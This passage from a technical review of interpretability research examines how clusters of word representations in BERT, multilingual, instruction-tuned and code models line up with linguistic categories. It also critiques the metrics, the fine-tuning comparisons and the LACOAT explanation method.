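| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% |

The two multilingual models are clearly ahead. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that learning many languages makes a model learn more about grammar, and that lacking capital letters does the same for uncased BERT. But they also report that much of the lead comes from how the models split words. A vocabulary shared by many languages contains a lot of short letter strings, so multilingual models cut English words into more pieces. N-grams match up to 48% of a model's clusters, and suffixes match 25% of the clusters in XLM-RoBERTa but only 1% in cased BERT, so much of XLM-RoBERTa's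 72.4% reflects spelling.

The multilingual models also match more parts of speech, so spelling isn't the whole explanation. Still, a high alignment score doesn't make a model better at language tasks. XLNet has the lowest alignment in the table but beats BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests.

The ranking of the categories is less stable than the ranking of the models might suggest. Sajjad and colleagues found more matches for parts of speech than for semantic tags in every model, and concluded that the models prefer morphological categories to semantic ones. In the same cased BERT, without any fine-tuning, Durrani and colleagues found the opposite order:

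| Category set | News text, 1,000 clusters, 90% threshold | Film reviews, 600 clusters, 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 13% | 17.6% |
| Semantic tags | 7% | 23.5% |
| Chunks | at most 7% | 27.3% |
| CCG supertags | at most 14% | 20.6% |

The "at most" figures are the highest for any of the seven models. The threshold for the film reviews was stricter, which on its own should have lowered the numbers, so the higher values must come from the text, the choice of words or the number of clusters. A figure such as "7% of BERT's clusters are semantic" therefore depends as much on the particular sample as on BERT.

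### What changes from layer to layer

Comparisons between layers are more informative because the words and categories stay the same. Most of the seven models show a similar sequence.

In the embedding layer, many clusters consist of words that share a string of letters. Dalvi and colleagues attribute this to subword splitting, since averaging the pieces puts words with a common piece close together. This happens whether the piece has a meaning, like "ful", or not, like "ome". The number of these clusters falls in each later layer of BERT. Suffix clusters peak slightly later, in the lower-middle layers, perhaps because a suffix often indicates a word's grammatical class. In RoBERTa and XLNet, their number declines from the start.

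Matches with WordNet and LIWC are also most common in the embedding and lower layers, where clusters group words for family relations, for example, or for directions in space. Sajjad and colleagues attribute the decline in higher layers to the fact that the vectors there depend more on the sentence, while both lists ignore context, as the embedding layer largely does. The upper layers may therefore contain no less meaning, but group words by what they mean in a particular sentence, which a fixed list can't record.

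Parts of speech, semantic tags, chunks and CCG supertags show the opposite pattern, with few matches in the lower layers and most in the middle and upper ones, around layers 8 to 10. These tags depend on how a word is used, so the model has to combine information from several words before its vectors can reflect them. Matches for casing also rise in these layers, even though casing is visible in the spelling. More than 98% of the clusters that match a casing pattern consist of named entities, so the rise probably reflects names rather than capital letters.

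Clusters of sentence-initial words appear only in BERT's last layers. Dalvi and colleagues found this unexpected because the embedding layer already includes position vectors, yet none of its clusters is based on position. This may be because the vectors for different words are much further apart than the vectors for different positions, so the word itself determines the clusters until context weakens its influence.

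In the last layers, matches between clusters and grammatical categories drop sharply in XLNet and multilingual BERT but less in the English versions of BERT. The researchers think these layers adapt to the model's training task of predicting words, and so form clusters that have no name in linguistics. This is plausible but untested, and matches would also drop if the clusters had become less coherent.

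Dalvi et al. and Sajjad et al. divide each category's cluster count by its maximum across layers before plotting it. Their curves therefore show in which layer a category peaks, but not how many clusters match it. For example, LIWC matches at most 186 clusters in any layer of uncased BERT and at most 65 in any layer of multilingual BERT, but both curves peak at the same height.

ALBERT's matches vary much less between layers than those of the other models, and its last layers still contain clusters for all the categories. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to ALBERT using the same weights in all twelve layers, whereas most transformers learn separate weights for each layer. Their explanation for the other models, that growing context produces the sequence from spelling to grammar, therefore seems incomplete, because ALBERT also mixes in context at every layer but shows the sequence less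 strongly. Separate weights, which allow layers to specialize, seem to be part of the cause.

### Present in a layer or dominant in it

Probing provides evidence against the conclusion that BERT works out grammar in its middle layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained classifiers on every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B. Some classifiers predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and others predicted its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share.

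For English, a linear classifier identified inflection with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. Its accuracy for the lexeme was 80% to 100% in the early layers and then fell, most steeply in BERT and similar models. Information about inflection is therefore available even in the lower layers, where few clusters match a part of speech. In those layers, differences between individual words determine most of the distance between vectors. As these differences weaken in later layers, grammatical differences have more influence on which vectors are grouped together.

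Li and Subramani point out that the two tasks aren't equally hard, because there are far more lexemes than inflections. The lexeme classifiers also did hardly better than classifiers trained on random labels, so their early success may come mostly from recognizing word forms. The inflection result is more reliable, because accuracy was 40 to 60 percentage points above the control.

Clusters from newer models only partly follow BERT's sequence. Specht and colleagues found that grammatical clusters remain common through the first half of Llama-3.1-8B and the first two thirds of Qwen3-8B. After that, their share shrinks and clusters that are both grammatical and semantic become more common. In the late layers, more clusters reflect the next token as well as the current one, which supports the idea that the last layers shift towards prediction. The comparison with BERT is loose because the labels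 did not include spelling. The late results also leave out most of the text, since the clusters contain only about 40% of the tokens in later layers, compared with about 65% in early ones.

Repeating the BERT procedure unchanged on newer models could also give misleading results for another reason. Li and Subramani found that in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few directions account for nearly all the variance. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, single values reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Ward's method would group the vectors in those layers mainly by those directions, so a drop in grammatical matches there might not mean that the layers encode less grammatical information.

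### Clusters without a match

The share of clusters that match none of the categories ranges from 27.6% in XLM-RoBERTa to 56.4% in XLNet. Dalvi and colleagues sort the unmatched clusters in BERT into three groups.

Some clusters match no category because they combine several existing ones. One contains several forms of verbs, so no single verb tag covers 90% of it. Another mixes singular and plural nouns for food and plants. It has no match because the tags separate singular from plural and WordNet separates food from plants.

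Other clusters, such as one of compound words, are easy to interpret but match nothing in the lists. The rest are uninterpretable. These are probably the smallest group in BERT's final layer, since annotators found only 13% of the clusters there meaningless.

Sajjad and colleagues write that combinations of three categories explain a majority of the unmatched clusters, but their own figures support this poorly. In cased BERT, single part-of-speech tags match 13% of all clusters, pairs another 11% and triples another 14%, for a total of 38%. Even combinations of six tags raise the total only to 47%. The total for up to three tags exceeds half only in the two multilingual models. Combinations are also a weak form of explanation, because 48 tags can form 17,296 triples, and many of them, unlike "verbs in any form", aren't natural categories.

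The share of unmatched clusters is a poor estimate of how much a model has learned that linguists have not described. A cluster can match a category and still reflect a finer distinction that the category misses. For example, the cluster of percentages and the cluster of sums of money both match "cardinal number". A cluster can also go unmatched because it falls just short of the threshold, so one with 89% nouns is counted the same as one with no pattern.

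### What the measure rewards

Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, distinguish two properties of a good clustering. It is homogeneous if each cluster contains members of only one category, and complete if all members of a category are in the same cluster. With $H(C)$ as the entropy, or uncertainty, of the categories and $H(K)$ as that of the clusters, they define

$$h = 1 - \frac{H(C \mid K)}{H(C)}, \qquad c = 1 - \frac{H(K \mid C)}{H(K)}.$$

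Here $H(C \mid K)$ is the uncertainty about an item's category that remains once its cluster is known, and $H(K \mid C)$ is the reverse. Suppose a sample has 400 past-tense verbs and 400 plural nouns. If each category forms one cluster, $h$ and $c$ are both 1. If each category is split into ten pure clusters of 40, $h$ is still 1 but $c$ falls to 0.23. Alignment and coverage are 100% in both cases, because neither measures completeness.

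Low completeness isn't necessarily a fault in this research, because splitting the nouns into towns, hockey teams and musical instruments would be a discovery. Splitting them at random would be a failure, but alignment doesn't distinguish between the two splits. Alignment also tends to rise with the number of clusters. Purity is perfect when every item has its own cluster, as Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* notes. Such a clustering would also get the maximum combined score from Hawasly and colleagues if they didn't exclude clusters with five or fewer distinct words.

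Clusters can match tags by chance, especially when the cluster is small or the tag is broad. Suppose 60% of the words in a sample are nouns. Two random words then have a 36% chance of both being nouns, while 20 random words have only a 0.4% chance of being at least 90% nouns. For a tag that covers 5% of words, the chance that two random words both have it is 0.25%. Since the average cluster in these studies has more than 200 occurrences, chance can't explain most of the matches, but it could inflate the counts for broad tags and for small clusters.

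The number of occurrences can also be misleading. A cluster with ten occurrences each of "table" and "chair" has 20 members but only two distinct words, so it is hardly better evidence of a noun category than the pair alone. Durrani and colleagues and Hawasly and colleagues require at least six distinct words, which helps but isn't always enough when researchers count every occurrence. For example, a cluster with 95 occurrences of "said" and one each of five unrelated words meets this minimum and passes as a cluster of past-tense verbs, because 95% of its members are "said".

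Coverage also depends on which words are included in the sample. Hawasly and colleagues clustered vectors from layer 20 of Llama-2-7B twice, once with all words and once without those that occur fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. Removing these words lowered alignment with parts of speech only from 27.5% to 22.2%, but it lowered coverage from 55.6% to 28.9%. Some tags apply to just a few very common words, such as "the" or "to", and those tags can't be matched once the words are removed. Dropping closed-class words, as Dalvi and colleagues did, has the same effect.

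Errors by the automatic taggers add noise. On their own test data, the taggers that Sajjad and colleagues used have F1 scores between 94.9% and 96.9%. If a tagger mislabels 4% of words independently, a perfectly pure cluster of 40 words has a 2% chance of failing at the 90% threshold and a 21% chance at 95%. Real errors are more concentrated because taggers are least accurate on ambiguous words, whose correct tags matter most to the study of facets.

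The taggers are also built on BERT. If BERT represents an unusual verb like a noun, the verb may end up in a noun cluster and also get a noun tag, and the mistake counts as agreement. Hawasly and colleagues avoid this by using hand-tagged text, which limits them to datasets with such labels.

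## How clusters differ between models: fine-tuning, languages and program code

Two models can have quite different clusters that match the same grammatical tags, so tag counts are a poor guide to how similar the models are. Comparing their vectors directly doesn't work well either, because each model has its own coordinates. But if both models process the same text, their clusters divide up the same set of words, and researchers can check which words share a cluster in both.

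### Comparing clusters by their members

To find out what fine-tuning changes, Durrani and colleagues ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text. They divided each layer of both models into 600 clusters with Ward's method. A cluster $C_1$ from one model matches a cluster $C_2$ from the other if

$$\frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1|} \ge 0.95.$$

This is the rule they use for grammatical tags, with a cluster in place of the tag. It allows few words to be lost but does not limit how many others are added. A cluster of 40 words that loses three of them has no match, but it counts as fully preserved if all 40 end up in a cluster of 400.

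Specht and colleagues avoid matching individual clusters by looking at pairs of tokens. Their algorithm gives each token $i$ a list $P_i$ of membership values, one per cluster. In one model, the similarity of two tokens is

$$s_P(i,j) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert P_i - P_j \rVert_1,$$

which is 1 if both belong fully to the same cluster and 0 if they belong fully to different ones. The alignment score of two models is 1 minus the average difference between $s_P(i,j)$ and $s_Q(i,j)$ over all pairs. When every token belongs to exactly one cluster, the score is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, a measure called the Rand index.

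Even unrelated clusterings score above 0 on this scale. In later layers, the algorithm leaves about 60% of the tokens outside every cluster. If their membership values are near 0, any two of these tokens count as similar. Two unrelated clusterings with 60% of tokens left out would then score about 0.64, so only values well above that are good evidence that two clusterings are related.

### What fine-tuning changes

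Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT on three tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In natural language inference, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third task is to detect hate speech. The researchers clustered the training text for each task.

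After fine-tuning on sentiment, the lower layers still share many clusters with the base model. The overlap shrinks with each higher layer and disappears at the top. Durrani and colleagues conclude that the lower layers keep general concepts from pre-training while the upper layers adapt to the task. In ALBERT, only the first two or three layers overlap with the base model. Because ALBERT's layers share weights, a change that helps the upper layers with the task also alters the lower ones.

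Even in the embedding layer, only 52% of clusters match between the base and fine-tuned models for BERT, 46% for XLM-RoBERTa and 38% for ALBERT. Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that all layers change substantially. But fine-tuning usually changes the embeddings only slightly, and small changes can alter the order in which clusters merge enough for a cluster to miss the 95% threshold. When they compared layers within each base model, layers up to the fifth shared up to 40% of their clusters, and higher layers shared less than 10%. Low overlap in the upper layers is therefore common even within a single model that has not been fine-tuned.

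The fine-tuned models also have fewer clusters that match grammatical or semantic categories. The table shows the share of matching clusters across all layers, before and after sentiment tuning.

| Model | Semantic tags | Chunks | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.5% → 17.0% | 27.3% → 21.4% | 20.6% → 15.1% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 22.6% → 18.0% | 22.1% → 19.9% | 17.9% → 15.2% |
| ALBERT | 27.3% → 5.3% | 32.6% → 8.2% | 25.6% → 4.1% |

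Fine-tuning can raise or lower the share of clusters that match a part of speech, depending on the task. In base BERT, at most 23% of a layer's clusters match one. This figure falls below 5% in the last layers after fine-tuning for sentiment, and rises to about 84% after fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging. The clustering method was the same each time, so the difference is good evidence that clusters reflect what a network has learned.

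The 84% may be too high, though, because the tags came from a tagger that is itself built on BERT. Hawasly and colleagues used hand-tagged text with otherwise the same settings and got only 47.8% for the last layer.

BERT may still encode parts of speech despite the drop below 5%. Earlier work that Durrani and colleagues discuss found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers without "catastrophic forgetting of linguistic phenomena". Both findings can be true because sentiment tuning moves words in positive sentences away from words in negative ones. Once that distance exceeds the distance between nouns and verbs, the words cluster by sentiment, even if a probe can still detect their part of speech.

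### Clusters that take on the polarity of an output class

Durrani and colleagues call a cluster positive if at least 95% of its members come from sentences labelled positive, and define negative clusters the same way. All other clusters are neutral. The base models have only neutral clusters. After sentiment tuning, positive and negative clusters appear in the upper layers of BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and from layer 3 onwards in ALBERT. The models tuned to detect hate speech have toxic clusters, including one of racial slurs in BERT's layer 10.

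The clusters' purity is unlikely to be due to chance. If half of all sentences are positive, 20 occurrences drawn from different sentences have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including at least 19 from positive sentences. However, the models were trained on the same text that was clustered, so they had learned from these sentences' labels. The clusters might be less pure on new sentences.

Polarity depends on the label of the sentence, so a word with no emotional meaning can belong to a positive cluster. For example, "film" might fall into one cluster when a reviewer praises the film and into another when the reviewer criticizes it. In base BERT, the same occurrences might instead split by grammar or phrasing, or stay in one cluster. A word's facets therefore depend on both the word and the task the model was trained for.

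The number of positive and negative clusters in a model does not reliably indicate which sentiment it will predict more often. Negative clusters outnumber positive ones in the last two layers of BERT, while ALBERT has more positive ones. Yet both models predicted mostly negative sentiment on 37,000 random sentences, BERT for 69.5% of them and ALBERT for 64.4%. One reason may be that counting clusters does not account for their size.

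Models tuned for natural language inference have no such clusters. Durrani and colleagues suggest that single words often reveal sentiment or hate speech, whereas inference depends on how two sentences relate. BERT also normally makes such predictions from the vector of the start marker, so the vectors of individual words don't have to contain the answer. For the other two tasks, Durrani and colleagues used words from the polar clusters to build test inputs that the models misclassify, which suggests that the models rely heavily on individual words.

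### Models tuned to follow instructions

A sentiment classifier only has to output one of two labels, so its upper layers can lose much of their grammatical structure. A generative model tuned to follow instructions still has to write fluent text, and its clusters seem to change less.

Specht and colleagues compared the training stages of Tulu-3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose intermediate stages are public. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check. The first stage brought the largest change. The models after the second and third stages had alignment scores of about 0.85 to 0.86 in most layers. All comparisons of corresponding layers stayed above 0.8, and Specht and colleagues conclude from this that most concepts form during pre-training. Unrelated clusterings would be expected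 to score 0.64 rather than 0, but the scores are still well above that.

The changes were concentrated in certain layers. Alignment dropped between layers 14 and 15, recovered from about layer 22, and dropped again in the final layer. To examine the first drop, Specht and colleagues matched individual clusters between the first two tuned models. The best matches at layer 14 mostly made sense, but at layer 15 a cluster labelled "Name beginnings" was paired with one labelled "Equality symbols".

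*Layer by Layer* (2024) describes a similar division in Llama 2. The first layer groups its inputs in a similar way before and after instruction tuning. From layers 10 to 15 onwards, the tuned model separates different tasks more clearly. This result comes from t-SNE plots, so the gaps between tasks may look clearer than they are.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found that tuning reduces the number of clusters but makes the remaining ones vary in more directions. A tuned model may therefore still encode fine distinctions that no longer form separate clusters. Studies that fix the number of clusters at 600 can't detect this reduction, because the algorithm always returns 600.

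### Clusters in several languages

*Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces* (Mousi, Durrani and colleagues, 2024) compared clusters across English, German, French, Spanish and Arabic in multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and the encoder-decoder model mT5. It applied k-means with 600 clusters to word representations from a collection of sentences and their translations.

Their first measure, CALIGN, tests whether clusters in two languages are translations of each other. They cluster each language separately. A cluster $C_s$ in one language aligns with a cluster $C_t$ in the other if

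$$\frac{\text{number of words in } C_s \text{ with a translation in } C_t}{|C_s|} \ge 0.8.$$

A word counts as translated if any of its ten most likely translations is in $C_t$. Both clusters need more than five distinct words, and their sizes may differ by at most 40%. CALIGN is the percentage of clusters that align with a cluster in the other language.

Their other measure, COLAP, tests whether a single cluster mixes languages. They cluster the text of both languages together and count the clusters in which each language supplies at least 30% of the members.

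The two measures can give different results. One cluster in a lower layer of mT5 mixes German and English words that contain the letters "olog", but these words aren't necessarily translations of each other. In layer 12, German and English colour words form separate clusters that align.

Alignment between clusters in different languages generally rises towards the upper layers, where more clusters are based on meaning. Lower layers contain clusters that depend on the spelling of one language, such as English words ending in "-ly" and German words ending in "-lich". Up to 42% of clusters align between German and English in multilingual BERT after fine-tuning for named entities. In base mT5, alignment reaches about 20% in the encoder but stays below 3% in the decoder.

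Chance can't explain these results, even though accepting ten translations per word is generous. If translations were scattered at random over 600 clusters, any given cluster would contain one of a word's ten translations less than 2% of the time. To count as aligned, a cluster must contain a translation for 80% of the words.

A high CALIGN score still doesn't prove that a model represents two languages in the same way, because each language is clustered separately. A German model and a separate English model might also both have a cluster of colour words. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that models each trained on a single language align better than shuffled controls, and that rotating one model's vectors recovers those of another. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the languages themselves and the world they describe.

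COLAP is a better test of whether languages share a region of the vector space, but shared spelling can inflate it. The share of mixed clusters peaks at around 50% in most settings. In the decoder of base mT5, it reaches about 80% for English with French and 25% for English with Arabic. Mousi and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the languages are related. However, German overlaps less with English than French does, despite being a closer relative, which they suggest may be due to German word order. A simpler possible explanation is that English and French share many identically spelled words, which start with the same vectors in a multilingual model, while Arabic uses another script.

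After mT5 is fine-tuned for translation, fewer than 20% of the clusters in its decoder mix languages, and fewer than 5% do in the decoder's final layers. This makes sense because the decoder has to produce words in one language.

Fine-tuning also raised alignment for languages that weren't in the tuning data. Mousi and colleagues tuned mT5 to translate between French and English, and its German and Spanish clusters then aligned better with its English ones. The model could also translate German, scoring 19 to 28 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. A model tuned on German scored 36 to 40, and base mT5 scored almost 0. Similarly, multilingual BERT tuned to find named entities in German and English reached F1 scores of 78% in French and 68% in Spanish.

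Mousi and colleagues argue that shared concepts help explain this transfer, but acknowledge that they show only a correlation. The base models score near 0 because they haven't learned the task in any language. Fine-tuning could therefore improve both alignment and performance without one causing the other.

These measures also lack a comparison with unrelated sentences. Specht and colleagues included one for English and Mandarin. They clustered text in both languages together and then recorded how each sentence's tokens were distributed over the clusters. For a pair of sentences with distributions $p_{\text{en}}$ and $p_{\text{zh}}$, the shared mass is

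$$\sum_c \min\big(p_{\text{en}}(c),\, p_{\text{zh}}(c)\big).$$

They calculated this for 5,000 translation pairs, and again after shuffling the Mandarin sentences so that the pairs no longer matched. The table gives the averages over all layers.

| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
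| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

Most of the overlap remains when the sentences are unrelated, perhaps because they share punctuation and sentence structure. The largest Qwen model shows the smallest difference from the control of the three, although without the control it would appear to share the most between languages. GPT-2, trained mainly on English text, shows almost no effect.

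In the Qwen models, the difference peaks around layers 7 to 10, much earlier than the alignment Mousi and colleagues measured. As in mT5's decoder, the later layers have to prepare a word in a particular language. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) found that shared concepts arise early in pre-training and that a language's alignment with them depends on its share of the training data.

### Clusters in models of program code

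Program code is a useful test case because a parser can label each token's role exactly, at least in valid code. For example, the symbol `<` can compare two numbers (`a < b`), open a type parameter (`List<String>`) or begin a block of PHP code (`<?`). These uses are facets of the symbol, just as the verb and the surname are facets of "trump".

In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues studied CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. They took programs from CodeNet, a large public collection of code, and dropped tokens that occur more than 15,000 times, such as `int` and `;`. They then used k-means to group the remaining 310,000 or so tokens into 350 clusters per layer.

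The parser Tree-sitter turned each program into a syntax tree, in which every token has a label for its grammatical role. The table shows how many of the 350 clusters in a late layer have the same label on at least 90% of their tokens. It includes results for CodeBERT and UniXcoder after fine-tuning to predict syntax labels, detect code that won't compile, or identify the programming language.

| Model | Before tuning | Syntax labels | Compile errors | Programming language |
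|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 328 | 341 | 306 | 295 |
| UniXcoder | 96 | 343 | 248 | 227 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 274 | – | – | – |

CodeBERT's 94% is far higher than any result the BERT studies found for English without fine-tuning. This is probably partly because code has rigid syntax and a few labels, such as the one for identifiers, cover very many tokens. The 328 matching clusters cover only half of the available labels. Sharma and colleagues warn that regular syntax can inflate the accuracy of probes, and the same problem applies to their clusters.

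They conclude that training on syntax sharpens syntactic clusters, while the two broader tasks weaken them slightly in favour of more abstract groups. This is true of CodeBERT, but in UniXcoder all three tasks greatly increased the number of matches. Before tuning, UniXcoder's last layer seems organized by something other than syntax. The text also describes only two or three unmatched clusters in CodeBERT after language identification, whereas the results table lists 55 at the 90% threshold.

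Many clusters group tokens by what they do. One contains `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, and another contains words that introduce a function in different programming languages, such as `function` in JavaScript and `def` in Python. Sharma and colleagues first had computer science students label 500 clusters, then used language models. When the prompt contained no code, GPT-4o labelled a cluster of `<` tokens "Opening Bracket", though the symbol marked a type constraint. The researchers then added sample lines of code and worked examples to the prompt, and reduced 1,724 different labels to 43 standard ones. A single annotator found 95.8% of the new labels acceptable and preferred 83.2% of the semantic ones to the human versions.

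### Edits that leave a program's meaning unchanged

If clusters reflect what code does, they should survive edits that don't affect its behaviour, such as renaming a variable. Sharma and colleagues clustered the code before and after such edits and paired each old cluster $c_i$ with one new cluster $c'_{\pi(i)}$, choosing the pairs that give the greatest total overlap. Their Cluster Sensitivity Index is

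$$\text{CSI} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{|c_i \cap c'_{\pi(i)}|}{|c_i \cup c'_{\pi(i)}|}.$$

A value of 0 means that the clusters are identical, and higher values mean that they changed more. Sharma and colleagues report an average of 0.288 across 14 comparisons and describe the clusters as robust. Three of those comparisons involve fine-tuned models instead of edits, and the average for the 11 edits is 0.312. If paired clusters are equally large, a value of 0.312 means that they share about 81% of their members.

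Renaming variables gave about 0.32, and randomly reordering statements gave 0.47, the highest value for any edit. Reordering can change what a program does, so some of that effect may be legitimate. Two other edits that insert extra statements also gave high values, 0.44 and 0.42. New tokens lower the overlap even if all the old ones stay together.

One kind of renaming gave exactly 0, which suggests it left the data unchanged. K-means can give different clusters each time, so the index also needs a baseline from clustering the unedited code twice with different random starting points.

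### Do clusters help people understand a prediction?

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether clusters help people understand why CodeBERT classified a piece of code as a given language. Three researchers saw the code, the prediction and the token that contributed most to it according to a standard attribution method. They also saw the token's cluster and a language model's explanation of the cluster. If the most important token is `<`, for example, its cluster can show whether it is a comparison or the start of PHP code.

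The token alone indicated the language in 24.3% of cases. In another 37.0%, the token wasn't enough but the cluster helped, bringing the total to 61.3%. Sharma and colleagues report this as an improvement of 37 percentage points. The researchers' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 for the token question and 0.53 for the cluster question.

The design favours the clusters because adding cases where they help can only raise the total. The language model that wrote the explanations was also given the language and told to say whether the cluster helps to predict it, so a fluent explanation may have persuaded the researchers. A fairer test would include random clusters with equally fluent explanations, or have people guess the language without seeing the prediction.

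## Explaining a single prediction with clusters

Suppose a classifier labels a film review "negative". A common type of explanation highlights the words that most influenced this label, such as "worst". Yu and colleagues argue that this explains too little, because it doesn't show which facet of the word the model used. Their method, Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT), therefore also shows the cluster that this occurrence of the word falls into. The user study with CodeBERT worked similarly.

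### The four steps

LACOAT first collects vectors from the training text and clusters them at each layer with Ward's method. It does this once for each model and task. Yu and colleagues used 600 clusters for part-of-speech tagging and toxicity detection, and 400 for sentiment analysis and natural language inference.

For each new sentence, LACOAT then:

1. scores every token by its influence on the prediction, and keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together carry 50% of the total;
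2. assigns the vector of each of these tokens to a cluster, using a logistic regression classifier that learned from the clustered vectors and their cluster numbers;
3. gives ChatGPT the sentence and the contents of the cluster, and asks for the most prominent relation between them.

The prompt to ChatGPT includes neither the prediction nor the correct label. When Yu and colleagues added the predicted label, ChatGPT described a link between the sentence, the cluster and the label even if the label was wrong.

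### Integrated gradients

To score the tokens, LACOAT uses integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. Let $F(x)$ be the model's score for the predicted class, where $x$ contains all the numbers in the tokens' vectors. The method compares $x$ with a baseline $x'$, here a vector of zeros. The attribution of the $i$-th number is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

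As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real sentence. The integral averages how strongly the score responds to $x_i$ along this line, and Yu and colleagues approximate it with 500 steps. A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its vector. The attributions of all tokens add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

A made-up example shows why the method uses a path instead of the gradient at the real input. Suppose two negative words each have a strength of 1, and the score is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. One word is enough to reach the maximum, so a small change to either word at the real input leaves the score at 1, and both gradients are 0. On the path from the baseline, the score rises until $\alpha = 0.5$ and then stays at 1. Each word gets an attribution of 0.5, and together they account for the full score.

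### Why LACOAT also clusters the start marker

The researchers can calculate attributions for the vectors at any layer, but at the last layer the start marker gets all the attribution. BERT and similar models predict a sentence's sentiment from the start marker's final vector alone, so changing a word's final vector has no effect on the output.

Yu and colleagues treat the start marker of every training sentence as another word, because LACOAT would otherwise have no cluster to show for sentence-level tasks in the last layer. A cluster can contain start markers, ordinary words or both. Word clouds don't work for start markers, so LACOAT displays five random training sentences from the cluster instead. In part-of-speech tagging, the model predicts each tag from the word's own vector, so the explanation is usually a cluster of words.

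In one negative review, the most influential word in RoBERTa's embedding layer is "worst", whose cluster contains both favourable and unfavourable comparatives and superlatives. In layer 6, the most influential token's cluster consists of negative adjectives and adverbs, and in layer 12 it consists of start markers from related sentences. Yu and colleagues find the last layer the most informative because its clusters fit the prediction best, but the explanation there is no longer about a facet of any particular word.

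### A correct prediction and a wrong one

In one example, BERT correctly labels a film review as positive. The start marker falls into a cluster whose five sample sentences also come from favourable reviews. The sentences have no other obvious similarity, but ChatGPT describes them as praising different aspects of a film and its actors. If accurate, this description tells the reader somewhat more than the label "positive" does.

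BERT labels another review as positive although it is negative. The sample sentences from its cluster include favourable phrases such as "manages to charm", but also the criticism "never quite lives up to its promise". ChatGPT finds no clear relation between these sentences and the review. Yu and colleagues think that an expert could take a mixed cluster like this as a sign that the prediction may be wrong.

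They then used a program that searches for small changes to a sentence that alter the prediction. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" corrected the prediction. The start marker moved to a different cluster, whose sentences ChatGPT described as negative opinions. (An appendix gives the labels the other way round.) Yu and colleagues suggest that BERT hadn't learned the idiom "laughing stock", which is plausible. However, the cluster didn't show this, and they had to edit the sentence to find out which word mattered.

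In a third example, RoBERTa labels a harmless comment with religious and cultural terms as toxic, and the comment's cluster contains insults and racial slurs. Yu and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa learned a bias that associates religion and culture with toxic language. They could test this by replacing the religious terms with neutral ones and checking whether the prediction changes.

Some apparent errors were mistakes in the dataset. For example, one review criticizes a film but is labeled "positive". BERT classifies it as negative, and the explanation correctly describes the cluster as containing critical opinions.

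### How well each step works

Nobody knows the correct cluster for a word, so Yu and colleagues tested each step indirectly. They first checked whether clusters match the classes a model was fine-tuned to predict. They set the threshold at 90% and, for sentence-level tasks, gave each cluster member the label of its sentence. The table shows the share of matching clusters in the last layer.

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa | Llama-2 |
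|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 87% | 83% | 86% | – |
| Sentiment | 78% | 95% | 94% | 67% |
| Toxicity | 88% | 99% | 96% | 45% |
| Inference | 0% | 82% | 58% | – |

(For Llama-2 on toxicity, the text of the paper gives 83%, but the cluster counts in its appendix give 45%.)

The 87% for part-of-speech tagging is much higher than the 47.8% Hawasly and colleagues reported for a similar BERT model, perhaps largely because they used a stricter matching rule.

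On the inference task, BERT labels 84% of sentence pairs correctly, so its start-marker vectors must contain a lot of information about the label. But none of the 400 clusters reflects the label, which Yu and colleagues suggest may be because BERT has not captured the task. BERT's accuracy indicates instead that LACOAT can miss the information that a prediction depends on most.

Yu and colleagues next checked whether the most influential token lies in a cluster that matches the predicted class. In the last layer, it did for more than 99% of sentences in the sentiment models based on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. They take this as evidence that the attribution step works. But the start marker is always the most influential token in this layer, and the model computes its prediction from the start marker's vector. That vector would probably lie among vectors from other sentences with the same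 prediction even if integrated gradients picked out the wrong words in earlier layers.

Finally, they tested how well the logistic regression classifier assigns vectors to clusters. They trained it on 90% of the clustered vectors and compared its choices for the remaining 10% with the clusters from Ward's method. For BERT, the accuracy was:

| Task and layer | First choice correct | Correct cluster among top five |
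|---|---|---|
| Tagging, embedding layer | 100% | 100% |
| Tagging, last layer | 84.19% | 99.05% |
| Sentiment, embedding layer | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment, last layer | 68.24% | 94.24% |

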